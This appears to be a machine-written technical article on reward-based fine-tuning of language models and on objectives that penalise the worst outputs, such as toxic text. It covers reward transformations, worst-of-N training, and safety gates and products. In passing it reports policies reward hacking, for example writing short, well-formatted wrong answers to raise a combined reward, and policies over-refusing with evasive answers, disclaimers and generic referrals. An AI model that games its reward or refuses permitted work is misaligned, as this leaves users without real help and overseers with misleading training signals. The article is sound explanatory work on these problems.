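# Penalising the worst outputs, such as toxic responses, when fine-tuning language models on rewards

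## How reward-based fine-tuning works and why averages hide the worst outputs

Reward-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a scoring function gives each response a number, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually aim for the highest average score. Many good responses can offset a few terrible ones in an average, but the terrible ones may matter most in a system that answers millions of people. Researchers have therefore built training objectives that give the lowest-scoring outputs, the *tail* of the distribution, more weight than an average does. Toxic text (insults, threats, slurs) is convenient for testing these objectives because software can score it automatically.

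### The three steps

The best-known form of reward-based fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train the first ChatGPT. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book (2026), divides it into three steps.

The first is supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained model only continues text, so it may well follow a question about the capital of France with one about the capital of Germany. Developers train it further on questions paired with good answers, still by next-token prediction, until it reliably answers questions.

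Next comes the *reward model*, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the idea to language models, showed labelers four continuations of the same text and asked for the best one. (They had found that people could not give consistent absolute scores.) Writing $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, they fitted $r$ so as to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible under

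$$P(\text{labeler picks } y_b)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

Only differences between scores enter this formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ziegler and colleagues fixed it by rescaling the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's outputs. Once a response loses nearly every comparison, lowering its score further barely changes the probability the formula gives to people's choices. A clumsy answer and a vicious one that both always lose can therefore end up with similar scores, since the labels record only the winner. The labels are also noisy. On four-way comparisons for two of the tasks, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

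The last step is reinforcement learning. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards those with higher scores. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before this step, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for comparison.

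RLHF is now one stage of a longer training process. Lambert places it between supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The objective below works with any source of reward, including a toxicity classifier.

### The objective, the update and the optimum

The standard objective is the expected reward minus a charge for drifting away from the reference model:

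$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The expectation also runs over prompts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ weights the divergence, and the whole term is called the *KL penalty*.

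Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are reliable. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the labelers were not judging. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, to avoid toxic text. Without the penalty, its sentences broke down into non-toxic strings like "cour cour cour cour". Both groups could adjust $\beta$ during training, raising it slightly when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when the divergence was below.

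To improve $J$, the algorithm estimates its gradient with respect to the policy's weights $\theta$ from sampled responses:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $R$ is the reward minus the KL penalty for that response, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word), and $b$ is a baseline, an estimate of how well the policy normally does on the prompt. Faal and colleagues used the score of the response that the policy produces when it always picks the most likely next token. This method, called the *policy gradient*, makes responses that score above the baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable. In the simple form above, one number covers the whole response, so if an answer opens politely but ends in an insult, the opening gets the same downward push as the insult.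 Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which both studies used, also limits how much a single update can gain by changing the policy.

The objective has an exact solution if one imagines a policy that can take any distribution whatever:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, write $r$ as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ and collect terms. For a single prompt the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum lies at $\pi=\pi^*$.

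The solution lets us calculate how strongly the objective can suppress a bad answer. Suppose a clean answer scores 1 and a toxic one scores 0. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimum divides the reference model's odds of giving the toxic answer rather than the clean one by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. At $\beta=0.5$, it divides them by only $e^{2}$, about 7. If the reference model gives an answer any probability, no finite score can reduce that probability to zero.

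In this idealised solution, good answers do not make up for bad ones, because the formula adjusts each answer's probability according to its own score. A real policy, however, is a network that uses the same weights for every prompt and learns from a limited number of samples, so training cannot adjust each answer separately. It has to trade some answers off against others, based on how they affect the average reward.

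### Toxicity as a test case

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, define toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. They worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, a free scoring service that many detoxification experiments rely on. Perspective API also scores attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack, according to its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

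A toxicity classifier takes a text and returns a number between 0 and 1. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, treat Perspective's number as a probability, since its developers calibrated it that way. So 0.95 means that the text is very probably toxic by the definition above, not that it is extremely harmful. A crude swearword can score as high as a death threat. Such classifiers also make systematic mistakes, for instance about text that mentions minority groups. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, turned the Perspective score into a reward by subtracting it from 1.

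Researchers who want to train their own classifier often use the Jigsaw comments. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"*, they come from a commenting plugin that ran on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. The training portion contains 1,804,874 comments, each with a toxicity value equal to the fraction of human raters who called it toxic. Faal and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if its value was at least 0.5 and as non-toxic only if it was zero, which gave them 144,334 toxic comments and 1,264,764 non-toxic ones. For that task, they dropped the nearly 400,000 comments that some raters, but fewer than half, had called toxic.

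The prompts usually come from RealToxicityPrompts itself. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and used the first half of each as a prompt for the language model to continue. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic. They sampled 25 continuations per prompt and recorded how often at least one had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. For the *non-toxic* prompts, this happened 48% of the time with GPT-2 and 50% with the far larger GPT-3. If every prompt were equally risky, 48% would correspond to a toxic continuation in only about one sample in 40. A model can therefore rarely produce toxic text overall and still produce some for half of its non-toxic prompts, given 25 tries on each. *GLaM* (2021), the paper on a large language model of that name, treats even one toxic suggestion in 100 as a serious problem for applications.

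Gehman and colleagues also tested remedies that use no reinforcement learning. Blocking a list of bad words lowered GPT-2's 48% only to 43%, while further pretraining on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%.

Reinforcement learning on the plain average did considerably better in some early work. Faal and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with PPO against a classifier built on the Jigsaw comments, then scored the results with Perspective. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 20 fell from 70% to 4% for toxic prompts and from 23% to 0.5% for non-toxic ones. Wu and colleagues started from a larger GPT-2 and measured the highest toxicity among four samples, so their figures are not directly comparable with Faal's. The average of that maximum fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward per response, and to 0.081 when they scored the text after every sentence and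 used the change in score as the reward, which helps the algorithm locate the toxicity within the response. Their result is weaker evidence than Faal's because they used Perspective for both the reward and the evaluation.

Training on the average reward can therefore help, but the conditions in these experiments made the task easier. The reward measured only toxicity, so a toxic answer could not make up for it by being useful. The starting models were also toxic so often that bad samples were always plentiful. Neither condition holds for an assistant that has to be helpful and is already mostly non-toxic.

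### How a toxic answer escapes the average

Two hypothetical policies each generate 100 answers. Both have drifted equally far from the reference model, so they incur the same KL penalty.

| Policy | Scores of its 100 answers | Mean | Mean of the worst 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 99 at +1, one at −10 | 0.89 | −1.2 |
| B | all at +0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Maximising the average selects A, toxic answer included. Judged by the worst 5%, B wins easily. (The last column is a case of *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, the average reward over a chosen fraction of worst outcomes.)

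The average does reflect the bad answer, though. With a baseline of 0.89, each good answer from A has a weight of +0.11 in the policy gradient, and the toxic one has a weight of −10.89, equal in size to the other 99 combined. Training would probably remove the toxic answer if doing so barely lowered the other scores. But moving from A to B gains 10.85 points on one answer and loses 0.15 on each of the other 99, or 14.85 in all, so A keeps the higher average. The toxic answer would have to score below −14 for B to have the higher average, or below −149 if it turned up once in 1,000 answers instead of once in 100.

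This offsetting across answers is one way toxic text survives training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses it when contrasting the standard objective, which measures average performance, with CVaR, which measures how a policy does under unfavourable outcomes. Changing the reward scale so that low scores count for more also counters the offsetting, since it lowers that −10 further.

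Helpfulness can also offset harm within a single answer. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) notes that RLHF typically trains on a single reward model for both helpfulness and safety, or on an improvised mixture of separate ones. Suppose the reward is helpfulness minus a *harm cost*, a separate score of how harmful the response is. An answer with helpfulness 5 and harm cost 3 gets 2 points, which beats a harmless but thin answer with helpfulness 1. Concentrating on the worst 5% of answers doesn't help here, because the harmful answer's total may be too high to put it among them. The remedy has to keep the two scores separate, either with a gate that gives harmful answers no credit for helpfulness or with a limit on the harm cost. Even with a limit, harmless answers can still offset harmful ones. The Safe RLHF method typically caps the *expected* harm cost, and the same paper objects that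 this guarantees nothing about the tail. If 99 answers have a harm cost of 0 and one has a harm cost of 10, the average is 0.1, which satisfies a cap of 0.2.

A toxic answer may also never be sampled during training. The policy gradient is computed from the policy's own samples, so a response that is never drawn gets no score. Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 1,024 samples in their style tasks and about two million samples over a run. An output with a probability of one in 10,000 would then appear in roughly one batch in ten, or around 200 times in all, and one with a probability of one in a million would appear about twice. A heavier penalty has no effect on a batch that contains no toxic outputs. CVaR doesn't help there either, because the worst 5% it selects is the worst 5% of a clean batch. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*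 (2025) trains a second sampler to draw low-reward outputs more often, so that the policy gets more updates on its rare failures.

That paper describes a similar gap in methods that skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The pairs come from a fixed dataset, so the policy may not learn to avoid a kind of bad output that the dataset lacks or barely covers. Giving the rejected responses more weight does not add examples that were never collected.

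## Changing the reward scale so that low scores count for more

The scale of the reward determines how many good answers make up for a toxic one. On the raw scale, a one-point gain on each of ten other answers offsets one answer at −10. Developers can make low scores count for more without changing the optimiser or the KL penalty. They pass each score through a function, called a *reward transformation*, that stretches the bottom of the scale relative to the top, and train on the result. This takes little compute, but its effect is easy to misjudge because it also changes how far the policy drifts from the reference model.

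### How a transformed reward changes the optimum

Call the function $u$ and suppose it is increasing, so that it never reverses the order of two answers. The exact solution given earlier holds for any reward, so putting $u(r)$ in place of $r$ gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,u(r(x,y))/\beta}.$$

The odds between two answers to the same prompt are then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_0\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)}\;e^{\,[u(r_1)-u(r_0)]/\beta}.$$

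Only differences in $u$ matter here, so adding a constant to $u$ changes nothing. Doubling $u$ has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Unlike a change of $\beta$, a transformation can make the scale steeper in some places than in others.

To give low scores more weight, $u$ has to be *concave*, meaning that its slope falls as the score rises. The average of $u$ then goes up more when a bad answer improves by a point than when a good one does. Economists use concave functions to describe people who dislike risk, such as someone who prefers a guaranteed 50 pounds to a coin toss for 100.

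### The centred log-sigmoid

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a concave $u$ from a probability argument. Suppose every response is either good or not. A reasonable target for training is then the distribution of the reference model's responses, given that they are good. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$. Raising the second factor to the power $1/\beta$ makes its strength adjustable, and matching the result to the optimum above gives

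$$u=\log p(\text{good}\mid x,y).$$

For a classifier trained on labelled comments, the rescaled reward is the logarithm of one minus the toxicity score. If two responses have toxicity scores of 0.05 and 0.95, training on one minus the score at $\beta=1$ shifts the odds towards the cleaner response by a factor of 2.5, while training on the logarithm shifts them by a factor of 19. The logarithm also shifts the odds by a factor of 50 between responses scoring 0.95 and 0.999. This is harder to justify, because the scores measure how certain the classifier is that a response is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is.

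A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't supply such a probability. Wang and colleagues therefore count a response as good if people would prefer it to some chosen reference response with score $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$. Under the comparison model used to fit $r$, the probability of that is $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. The transformation is then

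$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Far below the reference score, the transformed reward is close to a straight line with slope 1. Above the reference score, it flattens and never rises past zero. Wang and colleagues compare two responses that would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Few people could tell them apart, but with $\beta=1$, training on the raw reward multiplies the better one's probability relative to the other by ten. Training on the transformed reward raises that relative probability by 1%.

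The slope of the log-sigmoid never exceeds 1, so it shrinks every difference between scores, though it shrinks differences between low scores the least.

### The Inada transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, wanted a reward curve that is flatter at high scores and steeper at low ones. They based it on the *Inada conditions*, which economists use to describe a plausible utility function. Under these conditions, more of a good always helps, but each extra unit helps less. The gain from one more unit shrinks towards zero for someone who has plenty and grows without limit for someone who has almost none.

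A standard function with these properties is

$$U(c)=\frac{c^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma},\qquad U(c)=\log c\ \text{ if }\gamma=1,$$

where a larger $\gamma$ means stronger aversion to risk. It works only for positive amounts, and rewards can be negative. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore use it above a threshold $\tau$, the lowest score they would accept, and a straight line with slope $k$ below:

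$$u(r)=\begin{cases}U(r-\tau+1)&\text{if } r>\tau,\\[2pt] k\,(r-\tau)&\text{if } r\le\tau.\end{cases}$$

Using a straight line for low scores means dropping the condition that the slope grow without limit as scores fall. The settings that did best in the search were $\gamma=1$, $k=2$ and $\tau=0$, so a positive score $r$ becomes $\log(1+r)$ and a negative score $r$ becomes $2r$.

These settings reverse the choice between the two hypothetical policies described earlier, where A had the higher raw average despite its one toxic answer in 100. After the Inada transformation, A averages 0.49 and B 0.62. But if only one answer in 1,000 is toxic, A averages 0.67 and is preferred again. At that rate, A would lose only if the toxic answer scored below about −39, compared with −149 on the raw scale. The objective is still an average, so a rare enough failure has little effect on it. *Reducing the Probability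 of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, which uses a second sampler to draw rare failures, includes training on a transformed reward among its baselines.

### The worst of N samples

Someone trying to get harmful text out of a model can send the same prompt many times and keep the worst response. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, looked for the reward transformation that suits this situation. They measured success by the *worst-of-N win rate*, which is how often the lowest-scoring of $N$ responses from the policy is better than the lowest-scoring of $N$ from the reference model.

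Their first step is to replace the raw score with a *calibrated reward* $C(x,y)$, the fraction of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that $y$ beats, with ties counting half. A response at the reference model's median gets 0.5, whatever the prompt and whatever the units of the reward model. They then apply

$$u=-e^{\,tC(x,y)}\qquad\text{with } t<0.$$

With $t=-10$, the worst possible response gets a reward of −1, one at the tenth percentile gets −0.37, and one at the median gets −0.007. Responses above the median all get practically the same reward.

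Balashankar and colleagues also show that, for an idealised model with continuous outputs, the win rate and the KL divergence depend only on $u$ and $\beta$, so they could compare transformations by calculation before training anything. Setting $t=-10$ came close to the best curve they could find numerically for the worst of four samples, as did $t=-5$ for the worst of two. The median worst-of-four response from the reference model is only at about the 16th percentile of its outputs, so a policy can do well on the worst-of-four measure and still produce a toxic response once in 1,000 answers.

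### The same β does not mean the same drift

In this example, a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives a toxic answer with probability 0.10 ($r=-3$), a middling one with probability 0.60 ($r=0.5$) and a good one with probability 0.30 ($r=2$). The log-sigmoid is centred at 0.5, the middling answer's score. The Inada form has slope 2 below zero and is logarithmic above it. The exponential form uses calibrated rewards of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.85 for the toxic, middling and good answers. The formula for the optimum gives the following shares for each answer.

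| Transformation | β | Toxic | Middling | Good | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0.155% | 31% | 69% | 0.36 |
| Log-sigmoid | 1 | 0.53% | 55% | 45% | 0.11 |
| Inada | 1 | 0.014% | 50% | 50% | 0.16 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.025% | 43% | 57% | 0.22 |
| None | 1.73 | 1.0% | 45% | 54% | 0.16 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.68 | 0.12% | 49% | 51% | 0.16 |
| Exponential, t = −10 | 0.1 | 0.029% | 63% | 37% | 0.11 |

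At $\beta=1$, the log-sigmoid leaves over three times as much toxic text as the raw reward, because it shrinks the gap between the toxic and middling answers from 3.5 points to 2.8. It shrinks the gap between the middling and good answers far more, from 1.5 points to 0.5, so the policy also drifts much less. Halving $\beta$ lets the policy drift further and reduces the toxic share to 0.025%, well below the raw reward's 0.155%. The KL divergence is still only 0.22, compared with 0.36 for the raw reward.

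A fair comparison therefore holds the KL divergence fixed and lets $\beta$ vary. At a KL of 0.16, the toxic share is 1.0% with the raw reward, 0.12% with the log-sigmoid and 0.014% with the Inada form. Removing the toxic answer and keeping the other two in their old proportions would give a KL of $-\log 0.9$, or 0.105. Any KL beyond that comes from favouring good answers over middling ones. This preference accounts for most of the KL under the raw reward but almost none under the exponential form, which produces the fewest good answers in the table.

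Wang and colleagues note that the transformed reward requires a smaller KL coefficient $\beta$ to reach the same divergence. For harmlessness, they trained with $\beta$ between about 0.20 and 0.47 on the raw reward and between about 0.03 and 0.29 on the transformed one.

KL divergence is an average, so it is an imperfect measure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) discusses rewards whose distribution has a heavy upper tail, meaning that enormous scores are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A policy can then raise its reward without limit by shifting a little probability onto outputs with those scores, while its KL divergence stays small. A transformation with a ceiling, like the log-sigmoid, removes this incentive, but two policies with equal KL may still differ in their rarest outputs.

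### Why the threshold has to depend on the prompt

Each of these curves bends at some score, and that score has to be meaningful. For a reward model trained on comparisons, a fixed score such as zero isn't meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. This is harmless with the raw reward, because a constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels in the optimum, but it no longer cancels after a nonlinear transformation.

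Suppose the reward model scores a polite reply to an angry message at −1 and an insulting reply at −5. For a question about cooking, it scores a clean answer at 6 and an abusive one at 2. Both gaps are 4, so people would pick the better answer about 98% of the time in each case. The Inada transformation with a threshold of zero turns the first gap into 8 and the second into $\log 7-\log 3$, about 0.85. At $\beta=1$, training would cut the odds of the insulting reply by a factor of nearly 3,000 and those of the abusive cooking answer by a factor of 2.3. Training on the raw reward would cut both by a factor of about 55.

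Wang and colleagues avoid this by choosing $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ separately for each prompt. For harmlessness, they use the score of a canned refusal, such as "I can't answer that", because a refusal is harmless enough. A refusal is a poor standard for helpfulness, so for that they sample 64 responses per prompt from the reference model and estimate the score that 85% of the model's responses fall below. A reference value that is too high puts nearly all responses on the straight part of the curve, where the transformation has almost no effect, while one that is too low makes the reward level off before the policy has learned much.

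In separate tests on the helpfulness task, subtracting the reference value without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from the algebra. Applying the log-sigmoid with a constant reference value of zero produced a worse policy than training on the raw reward did.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues disagree with Wang. They use one threshold for all prompts, chosen by trial on validation data, and call this more principled and scalable than a reference value that depends on context. They get good results with $\tau=0$, so a constant threshold can evidently work for some reward models, perhaps when scores are centred similarly across prompts. The limited evidence on actual reward models favours Wang's position. Balashankar and colleagues used a helpfulness reward model to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts, and found that the relation between a response's score and its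 rank varied between prompts.

The calibrated reward removes the problem, because it depends only on rank. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same idea for a different purpose. Once the reference model's rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 for every prompt, the normalising constant $Z(x)$ has a known value, so training can target the exact optimum directly. But rank doesn't show how bad a response is. Balashankar and colleagues estimate the calibrated reward from 100 reference responses per prompt, and an answer worse than all 100 gets zero, whether it is slightly rude or a death threat. Their error bound implies that, with 95% confidence, the estimates for a prompt are within about 0.14 of the true values, which is imprecise for a transformation that has most of its effect between 0 and 0.2.

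### Harmlessness when drift is equal

Two of the three studies compared policies across a range of KL divergences, and the transformed reward did better in both. These two studies used conversations that Anthropic collected, in which people marked which of two assistant replies was more helpful or more harmless. They report how often a policy's answers beat the reference model's, but not how often the policy produces toxic text.

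Wang and colleagues used PPO to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 against a reward model with 220 million parameters. As judges they used a prompted PaLM 2 and a much larger reward model trained on the same preference data. When they trained for harmlessness alone, the log-sigmoid transform gave a higher win rate than the raw reward at every level of KL, according to both judges. Of two policies with about the same KL, the one trained on the transformed reward had fewer very high scores and fewer very low ones. The drop in very low scores is more relevant here, although the scores came from the small reward model used in training.

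The transformation also reduced generic advice that scored well under the raw reward. At a KL of about 14, the policy trained on the raw reward had begun to give similar answers to different questions, and many told the user to see a therapist, a lawyer or some other professional. Such advice is harmless but often useless. When the reference is a canned refusal, an answer gains little by being safer than the refusal, so training reinforces this advice less.

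Balashankar and colleagues used a larger PaLM 2 model and an even larger one as judge. For harmlessness with $N=4$, the exponential transformation raised the worst-of-N win rate by up to 5% over the best competing method at comparable KL. The best value of $t$ was −10, as they had predicted by calculation. The judge agreed with human preferences on 77% of harmlessness comparisons, so a gain of this size is believable as a trend over many runs, but it offers little protection against a determined attacker.

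### Rewards that flatten at both ends

Some later work transforms rewards to keep training stable, which can make low scores count for less. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend the plain sigmoid of the centred reward, $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, which lies between 0 and 1. This bound prevents very large rewards from destabilising PPO's *critic*, the network that estimates the baseline.

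Fu and colleagues compared their method with others on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 2 billion parameters, using general chat data. After one pass through the data, they measured how often each policy's answers beat those of the model it started from, correcting for length. The win rate was 0.1% with the raw reward, 70.8% with the plain sigmoid and 47.6% with Wang's log-sigmoid, which was slightly worse than no reinforcement learning. This is the best independent test of the log-sigmoid so far, and the result is disappointing. However, they compared the methods after equal training rather than at equal KL, and used a very small $\beta$ of 0.005. The benefit of their own method shrank under GRPO, an algorithm that has no critic and compares each answer with others sampled for the same prompt.

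None of their tests measured harm, and the plain sigmoid handles rare toxic answers poorly. When it is centred at zero, policy A, with one toxic answer in 100, averages 0.72, and policy B averages 0.70. Making the toxic answer worse cannot change this ranking, because that answer already contributes almost zero and cannot contribute less than zero. The sigmoid is convex below the reference value, so an objective built on it penalises a mixture of mediocre and very bad answers less than the raw average does.

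A steep slope at low scores also magnifies the scorer's mistakes, which is a good reason not to make it too steep. A concave function penalises a misjudged answer as heavily as a bad one with the same score. If a toxicity classifier wrongly gives a low score to a harmless sentence about a minority group, doubling the penalty doubles the pressure on the model to avoid the subject.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) applies a similar curve to the uncertainty itself. For a single response whose reward is uncertain, it proposes the pessimistic value

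$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the expectation runs over plausible values of the reward and not over the policy's outputs. If two equally trusted reward models score an answer at +1 and −3, the plain mean is −1, but with $\beta=1$ the pessimistic value is −2.3. This makes the policy avoid answers that might be bad. An answer that is certainly bad keeps its old score, so the formula doesn't replace a transformation that makes low scores count for more.

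### Adding harmlessness to helpfulness

Developers often add a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score. Suppose one response would beat the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another would do so 99% of the time on helpfulness but only 45% on harmlessness. Wang and colleagues use numbers like these to show that a sum of raw rewards rates the two equally. Adding log-sigmoids instead gives

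$$u=\log\sigma(r_{\text{help}}-r_{\text{help}}^{\text{ref}})+\log\sigma(r_{\text{harmless}}-r_{\text{harmless}}^{\text{ref}}),$$

and since adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, this is the log-probability that the response is good on both counts, provided that the two judgements are independent once the prompt and response are fixed. The balanced response now comes out 1.8 times likelier than the lopsided one, relative to the reference model and with $\beta=1$.

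The sum limits how much harm helpfulness can make up for. Once a response is as helpful as its reference, further gains in helpfulness add at most $\log 2$, about 0.7 points, in total, whereas the penalty for harm keeps growing as harm increases. The limit doesn't apply to gains below the reference, so a harmful but useful answer can still outscore a harmless but useless one.

In their combined experiment, Wang and colleagues counted a response as a success only if it beat the reference model's median on both scores. The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, even at low KL, where neither policy had yet learned to exploit the reward models. This suggests that the gain at low KL came from how the scores combine. The transformed sum also did better when they picked the best of up to 191 samples instead of training.

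The damage that a plain sum can do shows up outside safety as well. *Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*

A 2026 paper describes a model trained on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for correctness, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the share of correct answers fell from 26% to 9%, because the policy had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. The paper proposes shifting weight during training from rewards that have levelled off to those that lag. However, all responses at a given step share the same weights, so this method does not give extra weight to a very harmful answer, whereas a concave transformation would.

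Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested their transformation on a sum of this kind. They started from Google's Gemma 2B after supervised fine-tuning and trained two policies on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. The first policy's reward was the sum of the raw helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, while the second's was the same sum with only the harmlessness reward transformed. A larger Gemma model then compared the two policies' answers.

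Leaving out ties, the judge preferred the transformed policy in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. Ties made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, so the transformed policy won about 34% of the total and lost about 11%. A further experiment switched off one part of the curve at a time to see which part mattered.

| Version | Harmlessness: wins without ties | Harmlessness: ties | Helpfulness: wins without ties | Helpfulness: ties |
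| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full transformation | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| Without the steeper slope below zero | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| Without the flattening above zero | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

Without the steeper slope, the policy became evasive and lost nearly every helpfulness comparison that wasn't a tie. This over-refusal, or something close to it, is surprising because harmlessness counts for less in that version than in the full one, which should make the policy less evasive. Maura-Rivero and colleagues don't explain it, but they report that results were sensitive to the settings. An unlucky training run could also be the cause. Removing the flattening did far less damage and even improved helpfulness. In this experiment, at least, most of the benefit came from penalising low scores more heavily.

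The 75% figure warrants some caution because the policy trained on raw rewards performed poorly. It responded to a question about hot dog toppings with wishes for a great day and a disclaimer that it was not a doctor. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained both policies with the same KL coefficient, 0.2, and report no comparison at equal KL. Flattening the top of the harmlessness reward probably reduced the drift, as it does in the three-answer example, and raising $\beta$ for the raw reward might have fixed some of the same problems.

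This version also puts no upper limit on the helpfulness reward. A harmlessness score of −3 now lowers the total reward by 6 points instead of 3, but 6 extra points for helpfulness still offset that.

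## Keeping helpfulness from offsetting harm: gates and constraints

Adding helpfulness and safety scores lets helpfulness offset harm at a fixed rate, even with a steeper penalty such as the Inada transformation. To prevent this, developers combine the scores in other ways. Some apply a gate or a product to each response's scores, while others maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm across many responses.

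### A gate on the safety score

Meta used a gate when it trained its 2023 chat model. As *Llama 2* (2023) explains, one reward model scored each response for helpfulness ($R_h$) and another scored it for safety ($R_s$), both between 0 and 1. The reward was

$$R=\begin{cases}R_s&\text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s<0.15,\\ R_h&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The tag marks prompts that might draw out an unsafe response. On an untagged prompt, an answer that scores 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety gets a reward of 0.10, and making it more helpful can't raise that. Meta then converted the reward to log-odds, which turns 0.10 into −2.2, 0.01 into −4.6 and 0.001 into −6.9, so the reward keeps falling as the safety score approaches zero. Finally, Meta rescaled the rewards to balance them against the KL penalty.

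The gate depends heavily on its cutoff. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but the cutoff caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. If untagged prompts are like those in the test set, the other 45% of unsafe responses receive their full helpfulness score. A higher cutoff would catch more of them but also block more safe answers.

On tagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't affect the reward, so a bare refusal gets the same reward as an equally safe, informative answer, which encourages over-refusal. The gate can also rank answers wrongly because it compares scores from two different models. On untagged prompts, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets only 0.05.

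By the third of five rounds of training, Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by Meta's own reward models. With GPT-4 as judge, the final version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Those gains came from several rounds of new data and two training algorithms, so they don't show how much the gate contributed.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a smoother rule. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that multiplies the two scores:

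$$r=h\cdot s.$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for a response that complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline or minor one. The helpfulness score $h$, also between 0 and 1, rewards a response for doing what the user asked or for helping indirectly, such as by offering a safe alternative or explaining a refusal.

Suppose a user asks for an insulting message to send to a colleague. The scores below are invented.

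| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
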